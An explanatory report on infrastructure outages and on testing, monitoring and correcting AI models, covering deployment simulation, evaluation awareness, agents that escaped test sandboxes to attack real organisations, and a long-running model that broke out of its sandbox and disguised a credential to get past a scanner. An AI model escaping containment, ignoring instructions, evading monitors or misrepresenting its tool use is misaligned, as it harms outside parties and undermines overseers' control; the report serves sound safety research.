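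### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Two recent failures, neither involving AI, illustrate both problems. The earlier one began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) describes as the most popular AWS region.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to the software that maintains network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use. One program regularly produced a new plan listing the addresses. Three copies of a second program applied these plans, each running in a separate location so that the work could continue if one location failed.

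That night, one copy ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it updated DynamoDB's main address, another copy had applied a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote that plan with its older one. The faster copy then deleted outdated plans, including the one now in use, so DynamoDB's main address pointed to nothing. The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the three copies could repair.

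The extra copies protected AWS against the loss of a location, but the fault could occur only because more than one copy was running. The beta-factor model leaves out failures caused by the backups themselves. The outage was unexpected, but AWS controlled all the software involved, and a test that deliberately slowed one copy at the right moment might have exposed the fault beforehand.

Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., after 2 hours and 37 minutes. The disruption continued for almost 12 more hours because other systems had fallen behind. One of them manages Amazon's physical servers and needs DynamoDB to check in with each server every few minutes. Many of these check-ins had lapsed by the time DynamoDB returned, and the system tried to renew so many at once that they timed out before it could finish. Each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure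 for this. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which had recovered by 5:28 a.m.

New servers could then start, but a second backlog delayed their network settings. An automatic health check wrongly classified the delay as a fault and repeatedly took working equipment out of service. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off these automatic removals to restore the lost capacity.

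The effects reached beyond Virginia. Some customers in every AWS region could not run queries on Redshift, a data analysis service, because a defect made it rely on the Virginia region to check their logins. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. But servers that were already running stayed up, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier DynamoDB failure that also affected dependent services.

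### The US ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, L3Harris was replacing copper telephone lines with optical fibre at a remote Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The FAA runs US air traffic control, and L3Harris operates its telecommunications network under contract. According to an FAA account reported by MeriTalk, the network began to receive 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds after the work, and older equipment became unstable. Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic.

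The FAA stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Controllers used the radar and radio links that still worked to land them safely. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026) gives the government's figures of more than 18,000 cancelled flights and over 1.5 million affected passengers. NDTV Profit's *One Router, Over 9,000 Canceled Flights* (2026) reports that officials found no evidence of a cyberattack or AI involvement.

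The trouble at times affected both the primary and backup lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). A backup line protects against a cut cable, but it is less useful if traffic from the same network can overwhelm both lines. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford testified that he was surprised an installation at such a remote site could flood the network (Global News, *Faulty router installation, fibre optic flaw caused U.S. ground stop, FAA says*).

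The parties dispute the cause. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes Bedford and L3Harris at length. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy's testimony.

| Party | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Bedford, for the FAA | A fault in the fibre line prevented the new router from configuring itself. The technician forced the installation through, and traffic on a backup copper line then flooded the network |
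| Duffy | L3Harris configured the router wrongly and monitored the network poorly. The router itself was sound |
| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and the change from copper to fibre made the problem worse |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the new router's maker | The router worked as the installer had configured it |

These explanations partly overlap, since an incompatibility between routers might have stayed harmless until someone forced an installation on a faulty line. The FAA's analysis was still preliminary in early December, and each party had an interest in blaming someone else.

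Officials said L3Harris had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without trouble. By the rule of three, 68 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of about 4%, or roughly 150 failures among the more than 3,600 routers the FAA expects to convert. If the earlier installations used sound fibre lines, they would also provide little evidence about a faulty one. A laboratory test could include a faulty line along with old and new routers, so it might have found this failure too in advance.

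L3Harris says it did years of testing. Duffy has asked the transportation department's inspector general to investigate the company, including its testing before deployment, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). The FAA had already adopted safeguards for design changes after a similar router failure in 2009. Bedford told Congress he did not think those safeguards had been effective, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*.

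### What carries over to AI

The closest parallel is an AI provider going offline, which would stop every assistant that uses its model, much as the DynamoDB outage stopped services that depended on it. This may have little further effect if staff still do the work themselves and use the assistant only for convenience, but if the assistant has replaced them, the failure can spread to whatever depends on that work.

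Recovery could be difficult for similar reasons. Suppose 10,000 agents each send one request a minute to a service that can handle 30,000 a minute. If the service fails briefly and every agent starts retrying every five seconds, it will receive 120,000 requests a minute, four times what it can handle, so it may remain overloaded after engineers have fixed the original fault. Developers can make agents wait longer after each failed attempt, but the service's operator can't impose this on agents that belong to other companies.

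During the AWS outage, the customer support website moved to another region as planned. AWS had designed the site to bypass the system that supplied account information if that system failed to respond properly. But the system returned invalid information, which the site accepted, and legitimate customers were locked out. An AI system that gives a confident wrong answer can likewise fail to trigger a backup if the backup takes over only when the main system stops answering.

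Wrong answers differ from both cases in other ways. They are harder to notice than a flood of messages because a bad recommendation can look like a good one. The FAA could disable a single function on about 60 similar routers, but a developer may not find any one function in a language model that causes a particular error. However, a model's errors depend on its inputs, whereas a missing network address affects everyone at once. A hundred utilities that use the same model will not normally make the same mistake at the same time unless something gives them similar inputs, such as a regional storm or a notice from a common supplier.

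### Whether sharing speeds up repair

Shared systems also have an advantage, because one team can repair a fault for everyone. AWS disabled the faulty address software worldwide before correcting it, which protected regions where the fault had not yet appeared. L3Harris stabilised the FAA's network by blocking traffic from two sites. If every regional centre had bought its network from a different company, each might have had to find and correct its own faults, perhaps with less skilled staff.

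On average, this advantage can outweigh the risk. Suppose 100 utilities run separate systems, and each has one ten-hour failure every ten years. If they switch to a shared system that fails just as often but takes only two hours to repair, each loses a fifth as much time to failures as before.

But the shared failure stops all 100 at once, and the harm may grow faster than the number of failures. For example, suppose ten equally busy hospitals can each treat 15% more patients than usual. If one closes, the other nine can take its patients by each treating about 11% more. If two close, the other eight would each need to treat 25% more, which exceeds their capacity. A shared system can therefore make a disaster more likely even if it reduces the average time lost.

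Repairing the shared component is only part of the recovery. At AWS, that repair took less than a fifth of the total recovery time, and engineers had to restore some of their own internal tools before they could do the rest. A language model correction sent to every customer could fix one operator's problem but change an answer that another operator relied on.

Customers may also lack the information they need to check the repair. Duffy told senators that he could not get the network logs because L3Harris owned them. L3Harris disputes this. It told the Associated Press that it had given the FAA full access and that officials had reviewed the logs at its headquarters from 14 November. A utility that uses a supplier's model could face the same dispute unless its contract gives it a copy of the records.

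## How far tests can be made to resemble deployment

Several of the failures described so far, such as the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco, might have appeared in a fuller test. AI developers and government testers have tried to build such tests by replaying real conversations, simulating the systems a model works with, and giving the agents being tested access to the live internet. In 2026, agents under test broke into the systems of outside organisations, so a test can now cause the kind of harm it is meant to measure.

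### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a June 2026 paper by OpenAI researchers, describes a method called deployment simulation. It starts from conversations between users and a model already in service. Suppose a user asked for help with a budget, corrected the first answer and then asked another question. The researchers keep everything through that question, delete the old model's reply and let the new model answer instead. They repeat this for a random sample of conversations, after removing names and other identifying details.

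An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. For each known kind, a language model grades the answers, and the share it marks as bad is the forecast of how often that misbehaviour will occur in real use. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations to check the forecast.

Developers usually test a new model on prompts they chose for their difficulty. These prompts show how the model handles hard cases, but not how often hard cases come up. A random sample of past conversations contains hard cases at about the rate users produced them.

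The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use.

### How accurate the forecasts were

When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the 13 changes where it could be compared with OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, the simulation got 12 directions right and the prompts got seven, little better than chance. The simulation's forecasts of the rate itself were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

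It was harder to beat the simple assumption that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It came closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate had changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the other nine. A warning is most useful when behaviour changes, but a developer can't know in advance which rates will change.

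The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Such an error can have two causes: users may have started to ask for different things, or the simulated environment may differ from the real service. To separate them, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own time in service. With invented numbers, suppose the simulation finds 10 cases per 100,000 on the old conversations and 20 on the new ones, while the real rate is 60. The change in conversations then accounts for a factor of 2 and the environment for a factor of 3, which together give the full error:

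2 × 3 = 6.

For GPT-5.4, the test environment caused most of the largest forecasting errors. If it had matched the real service perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because a developer can improve its test environment but cannot collect future conversations.

Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was also the method's main success. The automated audit would have found it before release, but the researchers ran the audit afterwards, when they already knew about the behaviour. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misbehaviour that they knew of in ChatGPT across these releases, so there is little evidence about how well the audit finds others. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, but used software that they had updated after the model's release, so even these forecasts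 were not made entirely in advance.

Outside auditors can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful to an auditor with no other data, but not reliable enough to determine whether a model is safe to release.

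### What a replayed conversation leaves out

The simulation stops after the new model writes one reply, so it leaves out how a user might react, such as by objecting, following bad advice or asking for something worse. The researchers also tried simulating several turns, but their forecasts did not meaningfully improve. The missing turns therefore seem to matter little for misbehaviour that a grader can see in a single reply. They would matter more for a failure that develops over months, such as a control-room operator's growing trust in an assistant's labels.

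The users in the recorded conversations also chose their requests with the old model in mind. If a new model can do more, people will ask it to do more, and some will look for ways to abuse abilities the old one lacked. The researchers acknowledge that new tools, world events and new applications can change the mix of conversations.

The sample also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from companies that build OpenAI's models into their own products. A water utility's assistant would probably fall into the last group. The measured accuracy therefore applies to people's chats with ChatGPT, not to the deployments where a model is most likely to affect other organisations' systems.

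A simulation can also be too small to catch rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Graders can miss deception if a model's written reasoning does not reveal it.

### Models that recognise a test

A realistic test also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only during tests would get a misleadingly good result.

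OpenAI researchers measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in several ways. They gave a separate copy of the model complete transcripts and asked it whether each came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a safety test and for "metagaming", their term for reasoning about how it would be overseen or scored.

| Source of the transcripts | Identified as a test | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Metagaming |
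|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covert pursuit of other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to score well) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (a coding benchmark) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file with a standard name. Replayed conversations have few of these signs because real users wrote them. The copy mistook 5% of real conversations for tests, and these were largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

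These results show that the simulated conversations contain few clues that they are simulated. GPT-5.2 may still behave differently in real use, since a model may notice something without writing it down.

Tests are harder to hide from agents because agents can explore their surroundings. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what it can reach. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

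Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. Such a model may be reckless with real systems because it thinks its actions have no consequences. More realistic tests could make this mistake more common, because looking real would then be weaker evidence that a system is real.

### Simulated tools, networks and plants

An agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because each step depends on what its tools return. It may call tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, change code or contact other services. If an unreleased model used the real tools, it could leak information or damage something during the evaluation.

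OpenAI's researchers therefore had a second language model write the output each tool would have produced. They gave it the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool outputs and read-only access to some network services. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent, Codex.

To check the realism, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

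This check measures whether the simulation is plausible, not whether it is accurate. A simulated pressure reading of 4.1 bar looks as genuine as one of 2.3 bar, but if the main has burst, the agent can detect the burst only from the lower reading. The judge and the tool simulator also both used GPT-5.4, and a more capable model might detect differences that GPT-5.4 misses. The researchers separately compared rates of misbehaviour in simulated and real sessions and found them similar.

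Security testers use simulated company networks called cyber ranges. A range can reproduce the computers, software and security flaws of a real network, but it may leave out the employees who would notice an intruder or the other companies connected to the network. Running the same AI models on two ranges can show whether a result depends on the design of one of them, but not which range is closer to a real company.

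When agents belong to different organisations, a sandbox can reproduce the marketplace or files they share, with stand-ins for the other parties' agents. The natural way to check the sandbox is to compare it with records of real dealings between such agents, but few such records exist. Reid and colleagues recommend controls that depend on closing gaps in method, and they list multi-agent evaluation as one of those gaps.

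Engineers can check a replica of an industrial plant against the plant's records. They enter last year's pump and valve settings and compare the pressures the replica calculates with those the sensors recorded. However, most of those records come from ordinary days.

A water pipe shows why this matters. The pressure lost to friction rises roughly with the square of the flow. Suppose a pipe loses 10 metres of pressure (measured as the height of a column of water) at a normal flow of 100 litres a second, and a replica uses the straight-line approximation

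loss = 10 + 0.2 × (flow − 100).

The replica gives a head loss of 8.0 metres at a flow of 90 litres a second and 12.0 metres at 110, while the pipe's true losses are 8.1 and 12.1 metres. The replica would therefore pass a check on any ordinary day. But if a main bursts and the flow doubles to 200 litres a second, the replica gives a loss of 30 metres when the true loss is 40.

Engineers know the equation for pipes, so they would not make this mistake. But nobody has an equation for how a tired operator or another company's agent behaves in an emergency. A replica that includes them may fit a year of ordinary records and still predict an emergency wrongly.

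### Tests that reached outside organisations

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate, got past the isolation and looked outside for ways to pass the test. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) summarises an inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that 700 had joined the attack. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or how well it handled the incident. Axios'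 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert on 27 June had already led staff to suspicious activity by agents, but the staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents also reached other companies' environments.

The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. In four of the runs, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

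In another run, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely checks new software. Claude had not known the company existed, but it used what it obtained from that system to get further into the company's systems.

In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that the July review had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

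Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that on 5 August OpenAI disclosed two more escapes from tests, one of which ended in a break-in at a real website.

Unlike the two companies, AISI had deliberately connected its test to the internet, so that agents could download tools. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July, with seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

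The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. It says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being careful.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These shares can't be read as failure rates, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. The rule of three, like most statistics on test results, assumes that runs are independent, and runs that share the internet may not be.

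The test itself also made the behaviour more likely. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its task. AISI had not told agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary. But agents also acted this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

### Re-creating the incidents

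Anthropic later tried to reproduce the incidents in simulation. It built a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area, tasks that required a model to test the limits of its sandbox, and a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. The figures below are shares of runs.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox | Attack on a simulated Hugging Face |
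|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

A simulation can therefore reproduce some of this behaviour once testers know what to look for. Anthropic has added the three scenarios to its pre-release tests. It had not foreseen the incidents from its earlier tests, because none combined a hacking exercise with mixed signs about whether the environment was real.

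The percentages are hard to interpret because the software that ran the simulations actively tried to draw out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often such situations arise in real use. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had also correctly written that the situation was at least partly fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 might behave better with real systems, or they might excuse harmful actions there too by claiming the situation is fake, as Mythos 5 did in July.

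The simulated Hugging Face attack reproduced only part of the real incident. None of Anthropic's released models carried it out, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to be more willing to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. The scenario supplied notes that other agents had supposedly left, so it tested whether a model would join an attack, not whether hundreds of agents would organise one over several days.

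Anthropic also replayed the real transcripts with small changes, much as OpenAI replays conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays. The figure fell to about 23% when researchers inserted a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when the instructions prohibited access. Whether a test finds dangerous behavior can therefore depend on one sentence in the prompt, and each customer will write a different prompt.

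In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, as the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It revised this view in September. Mythos 5 barely changed its behavior in response to stronger signs that its surroundings were real until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks its models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were reckless.

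### Why live tests are dangerous

The rule of three gives a simple way to see the cost of testing on live systems. To show that an agent harms outsiders in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without an incident. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, those runs will cause three incidents on average. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, the tester needs 300,000 runs, and an agent exactly at that limit will again cause three. For any limit p,

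(3/p) × p = 3.

In a simulation, the three incidents would only have been logged, but on the live internet they affected real organisations. A tester can stop after the first incident only if someone notices it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions, and the earliest incident disclosed that month dated back to April.

Testers can reduce the danger by restricting the agent's internet access. AISI is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, and staff will have to justify internet access for each test. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test. But such limits can keep testers from learning what they wanted to learn. An agent that can read web pages but not post has no way to deceive a software maintainer, so the test can't show whether it would.

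Monitoring also has weaknesses. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the July incident. The model had written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Leaving a model's safeguards on would make a test both safer and more like ordinary use. In the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI tests, agents reached the real internet without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. Testers switch safeguards off because they would otherwise learn less about an attacker who gets past them.

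Replayed conversations are also realistic, and they affect nothing outside the test. Most of the danger comes from letting an agent act on systems that other people depend on, but it is hard to learn how those people and systems would respond without doing so. After its July review, Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

### How much of the gap simulation can close

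OpenAI's comparison of forecasts with real use is the best evidence that simulation can close most of the gap between tests and deployment. Most of the largest errors came from a test environment that engineers can improve, and the simulated tools became almost indistinguishable from real ones after a few additions. A developer can repeat the comparison at every release and correct what went wrong. The results don't suggest that the method has reached its limit.

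Barnett and Thiergart argue that even the most thorough testing will have limits as long as evaluators judge a model by the behaviour they observe. One of their examples is the "honeypot", a test that gives a model an apparent chance to do harm undetected. Evaluators find a problem if the model takes the chance, but a model that declines may be safe or may have recognised the test. Evaluators also have to know which dangers to look for, and may overlook an important one.

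More realistic honeypots would weaken the first of these arguments, since a model cannot behave differently for a test it does not recognise. OpenAI's results suggest that this realism is achievable for conversations, but AISI's experience with OpenClaw suggests that it is much harder for agents that can explore their environment. Better simulation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought of. Random samples of real use do help with these, because testers don't have to imagine each situation in advance.

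Neither side has much evidence about harm that passes between organisations. OpenAI compared its forecasts with how its own models behaved among its own users and employees. It did not forecast how a customer's staff, another company's agents or an attacker would respond to a new model, and old conversations contain little information about this.

Whether a test can reproduce these failures depends largely on whether their cause already exists when the test takes place. The security company that ran Claude's harmful software already existed in July 2026 and routinely checked new packages, so a simulated registry could have included such a company if a designer had thought of it. More imagination and more data about the real world would help designers anticipate causes of this kind.

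By contrast, the attack framework ARTEX did not exist when developers tested many of the models it later used. Developers could have tested those models only with a stand-in, and nobody could yet have checked how closely it resembled the real framework.

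## Finding and correcting failures after release

A developer cannot test a model against an attack tool that does not exist yet, but it can try to notice the first failures after release and prevent more. One precaution is a staged release, in which a small group gets the model first and the developer widens access as evidence accumulates. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 uses and the developer needs three days to notice the problem and stop it. The model will fail about 300 times in that period if it is used a million times a day, but only about three times in a first stage with 10,000 uses a day.

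A small first stage is slow to reveal rarer failures. At 10,000 uses a day, a failure that occurs once in a million uses takes 100 days on average to appear, and a developer eager to widen access may not wait that long. The first users may also never do the kind of work that triggers the failure.

### A long-running model at OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying.

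In one case, staff set the model to work on a public benchmark for training a small language model and told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to submit results to a public code repository. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and published its work. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential and wrote that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

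OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to retain its instructions through long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

To check the repair, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, and it was partly luck that the command timed out and did no harm. OpenAI then restored limited access. It published no detection rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much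 the monitoring improved.

Tests could have covered these failures. OpenAI reproduced some of them afterwards, and the model published its benchmark results during an internal evaluation, not in everyday work. From limited use, OpenAI mainly learned which tests it needed.

OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leak did no obvious harm, but a leaked password or a piece of harmful software would have been just as hard to take back.

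OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention since it restored access for internal users several weeks earlier. By then, agents in one of its hacking tests had broken into Hugging Face. The statement may be accurate, since it concerns a different setting, but repairing the safeguards for internal users did not prevent a failure in the test environment.

### Five corrections and four stages

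OpenAI's pause is an example of a deployment correction, in which a developer restricts or withdraws a model already in use. O'Brien and colleagues sort these corrections into five types, which developers can combine.

| Correction | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| By user | Block an account, or keep access only for an approved list | Attackers can open new accounts or steal approved ones |
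| By frequency | Cap requests per hour, users or applications | Honest customers with heavy workloads slow down too |
| By capability | Filter answers, shorten the text a model can handle, remove a skill by further training | Customers' software may depend on the lost feature |
| By use case | Ban high-stakes uses, or limit the tools a model can operate | The developer must know who its customers are and what they do |
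| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power or destroy it | Everyone who depends on the model loses it |

The 2023 framework has four stages, which O'Brien and colleagues adapted from computer security. In the preparation stage, the developer lists likely threats, sets thresholds for action, decides who may act, and agrees on fallbacks with customers. In the monitoring and analysis stage, the developer collects evidence from repeated tests, traffic, user reports and the news, separates real incidents from false alarms, and passes the serious ones to people with authority.

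During execution, the developer first contains the harm, then repairs the underlying cause. If someone has used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, closing the account may contain the incident, unless the design is already circulating. Either way, the developer still needs to stop the model from producing another. During recovery and follow-up, the developer tests the repair, decides whether to restore service, and reviews why its earlier tests missed the problem.

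How quickly a company can respond to a failure depends on who has authority to act. In one of the paper's fictional scenarios, a model starts hijacking customers' requests at night, while the chief executive and head of security are asleep. The team leader on duty shuts it down alone, because the emergency plan allows it. O'Brien and colleagues compare such arrangements to Toyota's production line, where any worker can stop production. Giving more people this authority makes a needless shutdown more likely, so a company has to weigh that risk against the harm of waiting.

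### How a higher usage limit can create a new risk

The scenario in which a company raises its limit on requests shows how the stages fit together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent needs 300 requests to finish a task and makes five a minute. Under a limit of 25 requests an hour, it uses up each hour's allowance in five minutes and takes about 11 hours to finish. Under a limit of 500, it finishes in one hour. Businesses that had no use for the slow agent start to build products on the fast one, and hostile groups adopt it too.

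The company in the scenario learns of the hostile groups' campaign from investigative journalists. Its security team escalates the matter to the head of security, who has a plan ready for cases where users extend a model's abilities. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved as safety-critical, such as emergency services. It emails the other customers and contacts any safety-critical customers missing from the approved list to discuss fallbacks. It also informs government agencies and other developers. It lifts the limit again after several months, once it has identified the attackers and added more tracking.

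Lowering the limit targets the request rate that made the agents practical and keeps the model available for ordinary questions. But if the limit applies to each account, an attacker with 20 accounts can still make 500 requests an hour, so the company would also have to find linked accounts. Honest businesses would lose the products they had built on the fast agent, and the loss would last for months. If the company had first raised the limit for only a few customers, it might have discovered the new use while fewer people depended on the higher limit.

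### What monitoring misses

A monitor has to find a few harmful conversations among many harmless ones. Suppose a company handles ten million conversations a day, and 100 of them involve serious misuse. A monitor that catches 90% of these, and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other conversations, raises about 10,090 alerts a day, of which 90 are real. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 105 people working eight-hour shifts.

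With a higher threshold, the monitor might wrongly flag only one conversation in 10,000 but catch only 60% of the misuse. Eleven people could then check every alert, but the company would miss 40 cases of misuse a day instead of ten. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering an answer, and a high one for drastic responses, such as a shutdown.

User complaints can be misleading too. In the scenario with the hijacked requests, the share of unrelated answers rises to 30%, but only about one in ten of these reaches a person who could mark it as unsatisfactory. Customers' software uses the rest. The company has set an automatic shutdown for when users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, and

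30% × 1/10 = 3%.

The shutdown therefore occurs only when nearly a third of all answers are wrong, and only if everyone who sees one reports it.

Each developer also sees only its own traffic. The Monterrey attacker used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company's records would have contained the whole attack. An attacker can spread suspicious steps over months so that nobody connects them. Even a single company can be slow to recognise failures involving its own models. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

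Monitors themselves have security weaknesses. In October 2026, METR reported that, in a three-week exercise, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring of agents and found a number of new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had found several. Companies can fix the weaknesses these exercises find, but the findings also mean that a lack of alerts is not strong evidence that agents are behaving well.

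### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a government order forced Anthropic to withdraw a public model. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model: Fable 5 for the public, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted security partners, with fewer. Three days later, the US government directed the company to suspend access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

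The restriction formally applied only to certain users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A developer can make a narrow correction only if it already collects the information the correction depends on.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Whether this justified a withdrawal is disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion. The company also said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national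 security concern.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, and says the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

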